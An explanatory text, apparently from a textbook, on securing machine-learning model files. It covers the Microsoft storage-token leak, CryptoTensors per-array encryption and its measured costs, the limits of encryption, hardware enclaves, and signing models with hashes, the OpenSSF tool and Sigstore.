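In September 2023, the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link for downloading image-recognition models, and that the token in the link gave access to the entire storage account. The token exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. It wasn't due to expire until 2051. It also allowed anyone with the link to overwrite files, so an attacker could have replaced the models with malicious versions. Microsoft cancelled the token and said that no customer data had been exposed.

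Encrypting the storage would not have prevented this. Storage services commonly encrypt everything on their disks and decrypt it automatically for any request with a valid token. This "encryption at rest" protects against a stolen disk but not a stolen token. To protect against both, the owner can encrypt the model before storing it and keep the key in a separate system with its own permissions, so that a thief has to break into both systems.

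### Encrypting each array with CryptoTensors

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, propose a way to add this kind of encryption to safetensors. Their format is meant for large language models, but it encrypts arrays of numbers and would work equally well for a classifier. The owner saves a model as follows:

1. Choose which arrays to encrypt, and generate a random key for each of them.
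2. Encrypt each array with its own key. The encryption method also produces a tag, a short check value that reveals any later change to the array.
3. Encrypt all the array keys with a single master key, which is called wrapping, and store the wrapped keys and the tags in the file's header.
4. Add to the header the places where a program can get the master key and the key for checking signatures, and a policy stating who may have the master key.
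5. Sign the header.

When someone loads the file, their program checks the signature and a local policy, which might require a particular machine. It then sends the header and details of the machine to a key broker, a separate service that holds the master key. The broker checks the signature and its own policy, and releases the key if both checks pass. The program uses the master key to unwrap the array keys, and it decrypts each array the first time the model needs it.

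Wrapping makes it easy to change the master key. A ResNet-18 has about 120 arrays and 47 MB of weights. To replace its master key, the owner re-encrypts only the roughly 120 array keys, which at 32 bytes each total less than 4 KB, and doesn't have to re-encrypt the weights. But anyone who kept the old file and the old master key can still decrypt that file.

Because each array has its own key, a program can decrypt one array without processing the rest. However, the master key unwraps all the array keys, so separate keys alone don't let the owner give different users different parts of the model.

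The header remains readable so that existing software can find the arrays. It shows each array's name and shape, and a final layer of 530 by 512 numbers suggests that the recogniser distinguishes 530 people. If the developer has listed those people's names in the header, anyone with the file can read them too. An encrypted array is as long as the original, so its position doesn't change. An ordinary safetensors loader can therefore open the file without a key, but it will treat the encrypted bytes as weights, and the model will produce nonsense.

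An owner can save time by encrypting only some of the arrays, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that encrypting the proprietary or retrained parts may be enough. This is reasonable for a classifier whose early layers came from a public model and stayed frozen, as in the TL-DMI defence. If training on private data changed every layer, any unencrypted array could still give an attacker information. As Zhu and colleagues describe the format, the tags cover only encrypted arrays and the signature covers only the header, so neither check would detect a change to an unencrypted array.

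The local policy is weaker than the broker's because it runs on the user's own computer, where a determined user could modify the loading program to skip it. The broker's policy runs on a system outside the user's control. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and leave its protection to others, so the security of every file depends on a system they did not design or test.

### What the encryption costs

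Zhu and colleagues measured the format on language models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion:

| Measurement | safetensors | CryptoTensors, fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to disk from PyTorch | 24.2 s | 37.7 s |
| Loading every array in PyTorch | 0.4 s | 24.7 s |
| Starting the model in Transformers | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
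| Starting the model in vLLM | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| Words or word pieces per second in vLLM afterwards | 115.9 | 112.9 |

Encrypting a model file slows down loading considerably but hardly affects the model once it is running, because the program running it, commonly Transformers or vLLM for language models, keeps the decrypted weights in memory. The encrypted file is about 99 KB larger, or a quarter of a kilobyte per array. Loading it in PyTorch takes about three times as much peak memory as loading the unencrypted file.

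The paper reports an average slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but its measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average about 13. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown on a first start. The test machine's hard disk would need more than a minute to read a model of this size, so a load time of 0.4 seconds means the file was already in memory. Reading from the disk would add the same delay to both formats.

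Most of the extra time comes from copying data, not from decryption. When Zhu and colleagues loaded one array of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds and copying took nearly all the rest. Better software could avoid some of that copying. At the same rate, a 47 MB classifier would load in less than a tenth of a second, so speed is no reason to leave a classifier unencrypted.

### Where encryption ends

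Encryption protects the file from people who don't have the key. An authorised user has the key, and their computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The user can then copy the weights from memory into an unencrypted file, and invert the classifier or share the file. An attacker who takes over a server while the model is running can do the same. The broker can refuse future requests, but it can't take back weights that have already been decrypted.

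Restricting a model file to approved recipients can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. Encrypting the download would not have stopped an approved researcher from sharing the decrypted weights.

Homomorphic encryption in principle lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is still too slow for most uses. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a single pass through a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes.

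### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a more practical way to protect weights in use. It is an area of a processor's memory that other programs, the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running in the enclave. A key broker can require this statement before releasing the master key. CryptoTensors policies can include this condition, so that only an approved prediction program on approved hardware gets the weights. That program can be written without a function for exporting them.

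This allows a classifier to run on someone else's computer without giving the computer's operator the file. For instance, a hospital could run a partner's model on its own machines while the partner keeps the weights confidential.

Enclaves need suitable processors, and the owner often has to adapt the software. Running a model in an enclave also slows it down, especially if data has to move repeatedly between protected memory and a graphics processor. The owner must also trust the processor's manufacturer. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to read the protected memory of Intel's SGX enclaves and extract the keys used to sign their attestations.

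Even a perfect enclave would not stop SMILE or other query attacks, so the program inside it needs the same query limits as any other prediction service.

### Hashes and signatures

The controls so far restrict who can read a model. A recipient also needs to know whether the file is the one its developer made. A hash helps to check this. It is a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight gives a completely different result. The recipient calculates the hash of the download and compares it with the one the developer published. This detects accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the published hash too.

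A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. But the recipient has to know in advance whose key to expect. If a program accepts whatever key the file points to, an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key and pass the check. A CryptoTensors loader finds the signing key through the header, so it needs a separate list of trusted signers.

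The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, whatever its format, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. This suits model repositories well, because an attacker might tamper with a preprocessing pickle or a Python file instead of the weights.

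Developers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that reduces the risk of a stolen key. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the developer can look for signatures that someone else made in their name.

A valid signature doesn't mean a model is safe to open or publish. A developer can sign a malicious pickle, and someone who unknowingly trained with GradLock would sign a file with private photographs in its weights. Signing also doesn't encrypt the weights, so anyone with the file can read them. If the owner of the forty-face recogniser signed its file, any recipient, including an attacker, could confirm that the model was genuine, and the attacker could still invert it.
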